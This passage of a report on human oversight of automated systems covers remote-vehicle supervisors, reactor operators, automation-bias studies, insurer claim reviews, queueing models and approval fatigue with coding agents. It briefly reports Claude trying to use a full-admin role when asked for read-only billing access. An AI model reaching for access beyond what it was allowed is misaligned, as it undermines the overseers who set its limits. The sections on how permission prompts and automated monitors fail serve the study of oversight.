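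The ordinance covers all three kinds of knowledge, though unevenly. The licence and the engineering qualification cover the work, the manufacturer's course covers the system, and the simulated faults give practice in taking over. However, section 14 requires only helpers to take the yearly course and the practical test. It sets no interval for retraining the supervisor, who could in principle take the manufacturer's course once and never practise handling a fault again. A careful company would also give its supervisors the helpers' test.

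### Whether the rules keep fleets small

The engineering requirement was controversial from the start. In May 2022, JD Supra (2022) reported that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, would approve the draft ordinance only with changes. One change would have let a regularly trained person with relevant experience serve as supervisor without an engineering degree. The final text seems to be a compromise, because the supervisor still needs the engineering qualification but the helpers fit the Bundesrat's description almost exactly.

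In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), Bitkom, a technology industry association of more than 2,300 companies, objects that section 14 lumps together different tasks and demands formal qualifications that have no direct connection with doing them safely. It argues that a general academic degree is not sufficient proof that someone can interact safely with a particular driving system, and that the rules therefore exclude capable people. Bitkom also argues that requiring the supervisor to be a natural person makes it harder to run large fleets. It wants the law to let an organisation be the supervisor, with individuals carrying out particular duties on its behalf, as in the British plan for vehicles with no user in charge.

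Bitkom's objection about degrees has some merit. Two of the four duties are to judge a proposed manoeuvre and to talk to worried passengers, and an experienced bus driver might do both better than an aircraft engineer. The engineer is better at interpreting the vehicle's fault signals and finding out why it stopped. But the ordinance already allows for this difference, since the bus driver can be a helper, and section 14 doesn't limit how many helpers one supervisor may use. The ordinance also accepts a technician's certificate, which is a vocational rather than academic qualification. The rules seem less of a barrier to large fleets than Bitkom suggests, although every helper needs a place on the manufacturer's course each year.

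Letting an organisation be the supervisor is riskier. A company can't take a practical test, so the law would still have to specify which employees must take one and which can deactivate a vehicle without asking permission. The British model might work if it specified both, but replacing the named person without doing so would bring back the vagueness of the AI Act.

Germany has little experience that could settle the argument. Kellerhoff (2026), in *9 Jahre Testmodus*, reports that German projects are mostly still trials, and that on 20 November 2026 the Bundesrat urged a move to regular operation. The town of Monheim carried about 120,000 passengers in automated minibuses, but it kept an operator on board until the last day of service. So nobody yet knows whether section 14 produces good remote supervisors. The slow start is weak evidence that section 14 is holding projects back, because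 Bitkom also lists inconsistent local approvals, duplicate safety checks and compulsory inspections every 90 days as obstacles.

### Reactor operators

Under Part 55 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, anyone who manipulates a reactor's controls, or directs the licensed work of those who do, needs a personal licence. Candidates take a written examination and an operating test, which for a power reactor includes work on a simulator of the plant. The licence covers one facility and only the controls that it names, according to the eCFR. The NRC in effect treats knowledge of a particular system as separate from general knowledge of reactors, so an operator who has run one reactor for twenty years can't simply start work at another.

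After they first qualify, reactor operators must go through a continuous requalification programme in cycles of no more than two years. They take a written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. The programme covers manual tasks that automation might otherwise take over, such as changing the reactor's power with the control rods under manual control. It also covers emergencies that most operators will never see, such as a major loss of coolant.

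To stay active, operators at power reactors must also work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. The eCFR defines active work as holding a position on the shift crew for which the plant's specifications require a licence, so observing doesn't count. Before operators who fall short can return to the controls, they must complete at least 40 hours of shift work under the direction of a licensed operator, and the company must certify that their qualifications are current.

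A quiet shift counts as much as a busy one. Sixty uneventful hours will keep an operator familiar with the plant, its screens and their colleagues, but won't teach them to handle a fault. They have to learn that in the simulator, so it makes sense to require both shift hours and simulator training.

| | German technical supervisor | German helper | US power reactor operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Engineering degree or technician's certificate | Three years in transport or the motor trade | Written examination and operating test |
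| Tied to one system | Manufacturer's course for the vehicle | Manufacturer's course for the vehicle | Licence for one facility and named controls |
| Retraining | No interval in section 14 | At least yearly | Continuous, in cycles of up to two years |
| Practical test of faults | None in section 14 | After each course | Every year |
| Minimum time on the job | None in section 14 | None in section 14 | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter |

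The newer Part 53 is meant for advanced reactors, some of which may need very little from their operators. It still provides for licensed operators, with sections on licences, medical requirements, and training, examination and proficiency, according to the list of sections reprinted on CustomsMobile. But the NRC's 2024 proposal for Part 53 also included a category of operator with lighter requirements, for reactors that could get through an accident without human action. The company running the reactor would train and test these operators itself, and they would work under a general licence instead of each applying to the NRC.

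The reasoning is sound, because operators who don't have to rescue the reactor need less practice in rescuing it. But it depends entirely on the claim that the reactor can stay safe without their help. If that claim turned out to be wrong in an unforeseen accident, the operators would be poorly prepared to respond. A regulator that relaxes operator training should therefore examine the design more strictly.

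### What training changes

Licences and courses show that someone has studied, but not whether training has made them better at catching a machine's mistakes. Psychologists have tested in the laboratory whether training has this effect.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers told everyone that the aid could be wrong, and half also saw it make wrong diagnoses during training. To measure complacency, the researchers recorded how much of the information needed to verify a diagnosis each person looked at.

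People who had seen the aid fail checked significantly more than those who had only heard that it might, but they still didn't check everything. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, some participants followed it, and they had tended to check little.

In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught some participants about automation bias and the errors it leads to. In a simulated flight task, these participants were less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the computer, but they were no better at noticing a problem when the computer didn't alert them to it. Such training can therefore help a reviewer who faces a doubtful recommendation, but it probably won't help a monitor whose alarm has failed.

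The kind of failure people see in training also matters. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016), in *Experience of Automation Failures in Training*, trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. One group used a fault-repair system that always worked, another used one that misdiagnosed faults, and a third used one that failed to detect them. A week later, everyone encountered both types of failure. The people who had trained on missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. They had learned that the system could miss faults, but apparently not that it could misdiagnose them. The training had also created differences in trust, but these disappeared during the test session.

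Practising on cases where the tool crashed or left a field blank would poorly prepare a claims reviewer to notice a plausible date that is ten days too early. The training examples have to include the errors that the employer most wants the reviewer to catch.

In another pair of simulation experiments, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that people sometimes followed a wrong recommendation even after looking at the data that contradicted it. Some discounted the data, and others seemed to look without taking it in. Training that only teaches people to open the right screens would solve neither problem. Asking trainees to say what they expect to see before they open a screen might help by giving them something to compare the data with, but these experiments didn't test that.

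All this evidence comes from small laboratory studies lasting hours or days, often with students, and the machines failed far more often than a good system does in the workplace. The direction of the results is fairly convincing, but they are a poor basis for predicting how many errors a trained supervisor will catch after a year in the job.

### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Ten days later, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Patriot's software tracks objects in the air, classifies them and can recommend or carry out an attack.

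According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry into the Tornado, the software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading for the Patriot battery. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were fully trained by the army's standards, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

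The Patriot crews knew air defence and had practised firing, but they hadn't learned how the classifier goes wrong or what a false missile looks like on the screen. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for many years, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that crews practised routine drills too much and never developed the expertise to question the machine.

The inquiry blamed not only training but also the software's broad criteria for classifying missiles, a probable fault in the jet's identification equipment, and the battery's lack of full communications, which left the crew with hardly anyone to ask. Better training might not have saved the Tornado in the minute the crew had. It would also have carried a risk, since a crew that waits to be sure may die when the missile is real. But the army could at least have included some false alarms among the real threats in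 its training, so that crews had practised waiting.

### Losing the skill

Bainbridge's warning that unused skills decay was mostly about operators who watch a machine for years. A study from Poland suggests that doctors' skills could decay within months.

*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked at four clinics that began using an AI tool at the end of 2021 to find polyps. Afterwards, doctors used the tool on some examinations but not others. The study measured how often the doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in examinations without AI. It compared the three months before the tool arrived with the three months after.

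Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After it arrived, they found at least one in 145 of 648 examinations done without it (22.4%). The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for differences such as patients' age and sex. If the cause is loss of skill, the doctors missed an adenoma in roughly one patient in seventeen that they would have caught a few months earlier.

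There is considerable doubt about whether the AI tool caused a loss of skill, because this was an observational study and other things changed too. The clinics carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Three months also seems short for people who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose much skill.

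The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, which is also below the original 28.4%. If the tool helps, and the patients and workload were the same, this figure should be higher than the original. Perhaps the doctors' skills had declined more than the tool could make up for, but it seems at least as likely that something else lowered all the figures.

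Another possible explanation is that doctors who are used to seeing a box around each polyp look less carefully when the tool is off, even though they haven't lost any skill. The result for the patient is the same, but the difference matters to an employer because attention might return after a reminder or a few unaided sessions, while a lost skill needs retraining. A better study would test the same doctors on the same recorded examinations before and after they used the tool, and include a comparison group that never used it.

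Employers should keep some unaided practice without waiting for that study, because the practice is a small burden compared with finding out years later that nobody can work without the system.

### What an organisation has to decide

The German rules leave the training to the manufacturer, which knows the system best and has usually seen more of its failures than any customer. But because the manufacturer has a product to sell, it may prefer to describe rare faults in general terms. It may also leave the market. EasyMile made the minibuses in Monheim, and Kellerhoff reports that its withdrawal from passenger transport played a decisive part in ending two of Germany's best-known projects. An operator in that position would also have lost the only company that could give its helpers their yearly course. It would be sensible for the manufacturer to teach how the system works and for the employer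 to teach from its own overrides, complaints and near misses of the past year, including the details that made each one hard to spot.

Refresher training at least once a year seems reasonable, since the German helpers' test and the American operating test are both annual. After an important update to the system, supervisors also need to see examples from the new version before they supervise it, because the update may have removed the faults they learned to look for and introduced others. People who return after a long absence should work alongside a colleague first, as reactor operators do.

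The qualifying test should contain realistic cases with known errors, along with plenty of correct outputs so that a trainee can't pass by rejecting everything. Attending a course doesn't show that a trainee can catch errors, and passing a quiz about automation bias shows only that they can define it.

A test of how well a trainee catches errors should contain many of them, because someone who misses a quarter of the errors at work can still get a perfect score on a short test. If a trainee catches a share c of such errors in the long run, the chance of catching all n errors in a test is c<sup>n</sup>. With ten errors, someone who catches 74% in the long run has about a 5% chance of a perfect score, because 0.74<sup>10</sup> is about 0.05. With thirty errors, someone who catches about 90% has the same chance. Where one missed error could kill someone, the employer should use the thirty-error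 test, either in one session or spread over several with the results added up.

The employer must also decide in advance what happens to people who fail the test. If they return to the job the next morning because the shift is short-staffed, the test is a formality. They need more practice and another attempt, and somebody else has to cover their shifts in the meantime.

Manual skill needs regular use as well as an annual test. A claims office could follow Bainbridge's advice about hands-on work by having the tool hide its prediction for one file in ten until the reviewer has written down their own date. If a file takes 20 minutes with the prediction and 30 without it, this raises the average time per file by 5%, from 20 minutes to 21. It also produces a record of what reviewers decide unaided, so the employer can see if their dates begin to drift towards the tool's, or away from how long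 patients actually need.

Supervisors can't always practice by turning the system off and doing its work by hand. A hospital may be reluctant to switch off a tool that finds cancers, and a robotaxi company can't let a remote assistant drive at 30 miles an hour over a slow connection. In those cases, supervisors have to practice with recordings or a simulator. If neither can reproduce a particular failure, the supervisor will be unprepared to take over when it happens, and the employer should rely on the system's own safeguards instead.

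## Information, time and workload

Training teaches supervisors what a system's errors look like, but they can catch an error only if they have access to the evidence and time to examine it. A medical director who knows the weaknesses of nH Predict may still approve a bad cut-off date if the screen shows only the date, or if 150 other files are due by the evening.

### What the supervisor has to see

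A supervisor needs four kinds of information about a case:

- The inputs. If someone entered a sprained wrist instead of a shattered shoulder, the prediction may be a good answer to the wrong question.
- Evidence that doesn't come from the system, such as the nursing notes or a phone call to the nursing home. Without it, the reviewer can only ask whether the output looks plausible.
- The system's known weak spots, at the moment they matter. A warning that the database holds only nine similar patients is more useful beside the prediction than on page 40 of a manual.
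- What happened after earlier decisions. A reviewer who never learns which patients ended up back in hospital can't tell good decisions from bad ones.

Employers will find news of mistakes the hardest to supply, because it arrives late and often not at all. A claims reviewer usually hears about a denial only if the patient appeals, and the complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that about 0.2% of patients did. If patients who are wrongly denied appeal no more often than others, a reviewer who wrongly denies 500 claims will hear about one, and may reasonably conclude that the other 499 decisions were fine. To correct this, the employer could follow up with a random sample of patients a month after the decision, including those who didn't appeal.

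Software makers often offer explanations of why a system produced an output. These can show a supervisor which inputs mattered, but they come from the same system, so they aren't independent evidence. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which clinicians received predictions from a systematically biased model. The clinicians were 61.7% accurate with the predictions alone and 63.9% accurate with explanations added, a difference that was not statistically significant.

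People who try supervising an automated system soon ask for some of this information. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to check selectively, for example by looking for points the system was likely to award unjustly or by concentrating on borderline cases. To do that, they needed to know the system's strengths and weaknesses. The workshops didn't measure which approach caught the most errors.

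### Doctors and a failing heart-sound tool

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether doctors notice when a tool that used to work stops working. In it, 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI tool also classified each one. The researchers told everyone that the tool had been 96% accurate in validation and was more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a problem.

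The researchers had edited the tool's answers so that it got steadily worse. It made one mistake in the first ten recordings, four in the next ten and five in the ten after that, which is no better than chance. In the last ten, every answer was wrong. The on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, which gave the doctors another sign that something had broken.

With the tool's help, the doctors classified 81% of the first ten recordings correctly, while the tool alone got 90% right. On the last ten, the tool was always wrong and the doctors classified 58% correctly, so they missed about four in ten of its errors. They did better than the tool alone, but worse than doctors had done without it.

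After the experiment, six of the 48 doctors reported that the tool had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 reported a decline. A hospital that expected its doctors to report this malfunction would have been relying on a small minority.

#### Why judging first did not help

Half of the doctors saw the tool's answer before they heard the recording. The other half first classified the recording themselves, then saw the tool's answer and decided whether to change their own. Psychologists call the second procedure a cognitive forcing technique. It is meant to protect people from anchoring on the machine's answer, and Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help.

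In the last ten recordings, the doctors who judged first got 52% correct, against 65% for the others. With 24 people in each group, the difference of 12.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 7, so it could be chance and doesn't show that judging first does harm. But there is no sign of the expected benefit from judging first.

Doctors who judged first were about as accurate before seeing the tool's advice at the end of the study as they had been at the start, so their listening skills had not declined. The technique failed when they saw the advice and replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Their confidence in their own first answers also fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the tool. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that doctors who had heard about the 96% blamed themselves for the disagreements.

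According to Schlicker and colleagues, nobody told the doctors in the trials after each recording whether they had been right. A doctor who disagreed with the tool four times in ten therefore couldn't tell whether the mistakes were their own or the tool's. This limited the use of having an independent opinion, because the doctor had no reason to prefer it to the tool's output.

However, other people could have used those first answers. Suppose that doctors working alone are right 75% of the time and that their mistakes are independent of the tool's. They will disagree with a tool that is 90% accurate on about 30% of recordings, and with a tool that is always wrong on 75%. The individual doctors may not notice the change, but someone who combines the first answers of 24 doctors would almost certainly notice it. Asking people to judge first is therefore worth doing on some cases, if someone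 collects the answers. Judging first may also preserve their skill.

The trial has limits. The tool's reliability only ever fell, much further and faster than it would in most real tools. The doctors also had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information, either of which would have given them more independent evidence. In a clinic, though, they would have been busier, and a subtler fault would have been harder to notice.

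### A time budget for reviewing cases

An employer can check whether reviewers have enough time by dividing the usable minutes in a day by the minutes a proper review takes. An eight-hour day has 480 minutes, of which perhaps 400 are left after breaks, meetings, phone calls and computer problems. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, one person can review 33 cases a day.

If the employer sets a quota of 200, each case gets two minutes. A reviewer with a 30-page file has four seconds to read each page and no time left to think or write down a reason. The employer would need six reviewers to give each of the 200 cases 12 minutes.

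One compromise is to review some cases fully and the rest quickly. At 12 minutes for a full review and one minute for a quick one, the 400 minutes cover 18 full reviews and 182 quick ones. This works only if whoever sorts the cases can pick out the 18 that matter. Selecting the cases in which the system is least confident would miss the mistakes it makes confidently, so some of the 18 should be chosen at random. The quick reviews might also not count as meaningful human involvement under the British regulator's draft criteria.

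The result depends heavily on the 12-minute figure, so employers should measure it instead of guessing. They could time a few experienced reviewers working through a random batch of files without a target, taking as long on each file as they need to be willing to defend the decision to the patient. The batch has to include difficult files, because a few of these can take up most of a morning. Timing reviewers under the existing quota would only show how fast they work when they have to.

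### Cigna's PxDx reviews

In March 2023, the news outlet ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a process at Cigna, a large American health insurer, that seemed to give the company's doctors almost no time to review claims. The process, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), uses a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses that justify each one. If a doctor bills for a procedure that doesn't match the patient's diagnosis, the software flags the claim, and one of Cigna's medical directors signs the denial.

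According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Even at one minute each, those claims would have taken about 300 working days of 400 minutes. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50.

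One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, which the test confirmed. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer who read his medical record overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

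Cigna disputes much of this. In a statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and said it has sped up payment for common, relatively cheap tests. It also said that the review takes place after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. It said that its medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

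The simplicity of PxDx is a weaker defence than it seems. A person can check in seconds whether two codes match, but software does it more reliably. A doctor is needed to notice what the codes leave out, such as van Terheyden's symptoms, and has to open the file to do so. If the screen showed only codes, spending even ten minutes on each claim would have added little.

Cigna's economic argument is better. Former executives said that an ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of these tests. Cigna used to pay such claims without looking at them because that was cheaper, and a 12-minute review of every one would be hard to justify. But the company could have kept paying them, or told patients that software had made the decision and given them a quick way to reach a doctor, though the second option might be illegal in the many states that require a doctor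 to review medical denials. Instead, the signature on the letter gave patients the impression that a doctor had considered their case.

The courts have not yet decided whether the reviews were adequate. In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed the main claim for benefits and three of the six named plaintiffs, but let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continue. According to Courthouse News, the judge relied on Cigna's requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. The case against UnitedHealth was allowed to continue for a similar reason, the wording of its plan documents. A fourth plaintiff left the Cigna case under the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August, leaving two.

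By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, proposed giving the two sides until March 2027 to argue whether the case can go ahead as a class action. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. The lawyers are sharing witnesses with a similar case under way in Connecticut.

### One person answering many machines

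When a supervisor handles urgent requests, such as those from a driverless car stuck at roadworks, the employer has to consider how long each request waits as well as how many a person can handle. A claims reviewer's files can wait until the next day if the employer allows it.

Suppose one remote assistant answers requests from 40 vehicles. On average, each vehicle sends a request every two hours, and each request takes 90 seconds, including the time to understand the scene. (These figures are illustrative, because none of the companies that Senator Markey questioned would disclose how often its assistants intervene.) The assistant receives 20 requests an hour and spends 30 minutes on them, so utilisation, the share of working time spent on requests, is 50%.

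That sounds like a job with plenty of slack. But requests don't arrive at even intervals, and some of them will come while the assistant is busy. In the simplest model of a queue with one server, the mean wait before the assistant starts on a request is

W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ),

where s is the mean handling time and ρ is the utilisation. With 40 vehicles, the wait is 90 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 90 seconds. The same model also gives the share of requests that wait longer than five minutes.

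| Vehicles | Utilisation | Mean wait | Requests waiting over five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 30 seconds | 2% |
| 40 | 50% | 90 seconds | 9% |
| 60 | 75% | 270 seconds | 33% |
| 70 | 87.5% | 630 seconds | 58% |
| 76 | 95% | 1,710 seconds | 80% |
| 80 | 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually all |

Going from 40 vehicles to 70 adds 75% to the work but makes the wait seven times as long. An assistant with 40 vehicles is idle half the time, and this idle time keeps the queue short. A manager who looks only at utilisation might overlook this and think the assistant could take on 30 more.

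#### What the model assumes

The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that handling times vary widely, with many short and a few long. It also assumes that one person answers the requests in order, never takes a break or slows down, and that the vehicles wait as long as they have to.

Some of these assumptions make the waits look too long. If every request took exactly 90 seconds, the mean wait would be half as long. The model also doesn't account for the fact that a vehicle waiting for an answer won't send another request. If each vehicle sends its next request an average of two hours after the last one ended, the mean wait is about 79 seconds with 40 vehicles and 327 seconds with 70. A company planning a large fleet should use this version, although the five and a half minute wait with 70 vehicles is still a long time for a vehicle to block a lane.

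Others make the waits look too short, and these worry me less in an office than on a road.

Requests tend to come at the same time, because a flood or a power cut affects many vehicles at once. If ten vehicles reach the same closed street together, the last one waits thirteen and a half minutes even if the assistant was free when they arrived. Assistants also need breaks. An assistant who sees a long queue may hurry, which shortens the wait but makes the answers worse.

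If two assistants share requests from 80 vehicles instead of each covering a separate group, each still has a utilisation of 50%, but the mean wait falls from 90 seconds to 30 because a request waits only when both are busy. An employer with several assistants should therefore pool their requests, unless local knowledge matters more than speed.

#### The fan-out formula

In the early 2000s, robotics researchers used a simpler formula for the number of robots that one person can manage, which they called fan-out:

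fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the person then spends on it. With a neglect time of two hours (7,200 seconds) and an interaction time of 90 seconds, the fan-out (NT / IT + 1) is 7,200 / 90 + 1 = 81 vehicles.

An assistant could serve 81 vehicles without keeping any of them waiting only if requests arrived at even intervals and the assistant worked without a pause. The formula gives an upper limit, which is useful for ruling out impossible plans, but an employer who uses that limit as a staffing level will create a queue that never clears.

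### Approval fatigue

AI agents are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files, running commands or moving data. The obvious way to supervise an agent is to make it ask a person before each risky step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, did this by default. The drawback was approval fatigue, in which people who must repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

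According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they evidently push back when they have something substantial to consider. Many also avoid the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

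To test people's attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through. Adding a person who clicked through the requests as the testers did would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89% to just under 90%.

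Readers should be a little careful with these figures, because Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for a change to it. The testers worked in a test environment, where a deleted database would not have harmed them, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Those who got through more than 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. Even so, 13.6% is so low that real users could catch several times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

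#### How agents wear down their supervisors

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that boredom is only part of the problem, because the way companies now build agents also wears down the abilities people need to supervise them.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user wants to get something done but must also slow down to judge whether each step is safe. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. To keep up, people take shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over time, they do less of the underlying work themselves and lose the skill they would need to spot a mistake.

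They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's approvals. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make the next user even less likely to look closely. This is the most original part of the argument, but it remains a hypothesis.

Anthropic's figures fit the claim that people's attention falls during a session. The claim that they lose skills over months is plausible, but there is little evidence on supervising agents in particular. The support for this claim comes from research in other fields, people's own reports, and early studies, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model.

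One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a plan is still unfolding. Still, there is some sign of adaptation. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. This shift from approving to monitoring is probably a better use of their attention, as long as they are actually watching.

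Another objection is that better-trained agents will make human supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that developers can't rely on users' ratings to produce such agents, because users tend to prefer fluent and agreeable outputs even when these make them less sceptical. This is a good reason to check approvals against an independent measure of quality. Agents might still become reliable by other means, but employers have to supervise the agents they have today.

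### What to approve, what to forbid and what to review

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action when AI agents carry out long, complex tasks. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

Asking for fewer approvals gives the supervisor more time for each one. A developer with 20 minutes a day for approvals can give 200 requests six seconds each, or ten requests two minutes each. The ten should be actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting stored data, spending money or publishing something. Mitchell and colleagues suggest offering a choice between alternatives for these actions, instead of a single button to accept or reject. They also suggest that people record their own view first, but the heart-sound trial gives some reason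 to doubt that this will be enough. With fewer approvals, however, somebody has to predict which actions will be dangerous, and the other 190 go ahead without a person seeing them.

Limits on what an agent can access work no matter how tired the supervisor is. An agent without the password to the customer database can't delete it. In one incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught the mismatch, but if the agent had lacked the power to grant such roles, the attempt would have failed even without auto mode. However, Anthropic describes running an agent in a sealed-off environment as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. People also loosen limits they find annoying. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line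 version had written their own rules to let some commands through, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

Reviewing results means letting the agent finish a sensible unit of work and then examining all the changes together. The reviewer can see how the changes fit together, which is difficult when they arrive as 40 separate requests. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with larger pieces of work, although users may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is unsafe. Reviewing results doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. Reviewers also need the agent's raw log, because the agent's summary may not match what it did.

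These differences suggest that an employer should first remove access the agent doesn't need, then require approval for the few irreversible actions that remain, and review reversible actions afterwards. An automated check like auto mode can cover the actions that no person approves, but it lets some dangerous commands through, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Once an agent has worked reliably for a while, the employer can relax the approvals, as the Singapore Consensus proposes. The employer should base that decision on the agent's record of errors rather than its approval rate, which may be high only because people have stopped reading the requests.

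Supervisors still have work to do when they move from approvals to reviews. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, though that includes directing the agent as well as checking its work. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when necessary, but goes back to reviewing each item when the work affects other teams.

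Anthropic also says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, the packages of changed code that developers submit for review. If a colleague who reviews them was busy 70% of the time, 25% more work raises that to 87.5%. In the simple queue model, each package then waits three times as long for review. Unless the team finds another reviewer or accepts the delay, the reviewer will start approving code as quickly as the testers approved commands.

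## How job titles, pay and targets hide missing authority

A code reviewer with a short queue has time to find mistakes, but may still let them through if the company counts every rejection against the reviewer. An employer can give a supervisor an impressive title, enough time and a working override button, then take away most of the supervisor's power with a bonus, a performance target, or a form that only people who disagree with the system have to fill in. The job description may not mention the bonus, target or form.

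### Why employers hand out titles

American overtime law gives employers a reason to call people managers. Employers must pay employees at least one and a half times their normal rate for hours beyond forty a week, unless the employee is exempt. Between 2004 and 2020, a manager was exempt if they earned a fixed salary of at least $455 a week and mainly did managerial work, such as running a department and supervising at least two people. Outsiders can easily check the salary, but the job title is often their only clue to what work the person does.

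*Too Many Managers* (Cohen, Gurun and Ozel, 2023) tested whether firms inflate job titles to avoid paying overtime, using 450,025 online job advertisements from 2010 to 2018 that offered pay within $50 of the $455 threshold. If firms were doing this, the share of advertisements for salaried managers would jump just above the threshold. The share was 1.4% in the $25 pay band just below the threshold and 6.9% in the band just above it, about five times as high. The 1.4% figure is unusually low, perhaps because firms had moved some jobs above the threshold. But 6.9% is still about two and a half times the 2.8% share in the $25 band below that.

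The comparison groups make overtime the most likely explanation. No similar jump appeared at other pay levels, among hourly workers (whose overtime a title can't remove), or in the five states that set their own thresholds. Some of the titles are also hard to take seriously, such as "Carpet Shampoo Manager", or "Director of First Impressions" for a front desk clerk. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a firm saves about 13.5% of pay on each of these managers. These firms lose staff faster, but the extra turnover costs them only 4–5% of wages.

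The study includes only advertisements that state the pay, and it identifies managers by searching titles for words like "Manager" and "Lead". It has no data on what anyone did at work, so it shows that many titles are suspicious but not which ones carry no real managerial duties. A lawsuit against Family Dollar, a chain of discount stores, did examine the work. Store managers said they worked 60 to 90 hours a week, mostly stocking shelves, running tills and unloading trucks, and spent only five to ten of those hours managing. Cohen and colleagues report that the court awarded 1,424 of them $35 million. According to The National Law Review, the US Labor Department also holds that a title does not settle whether someone is exempt from overtime pay, so employers need to check what the person does in practice.

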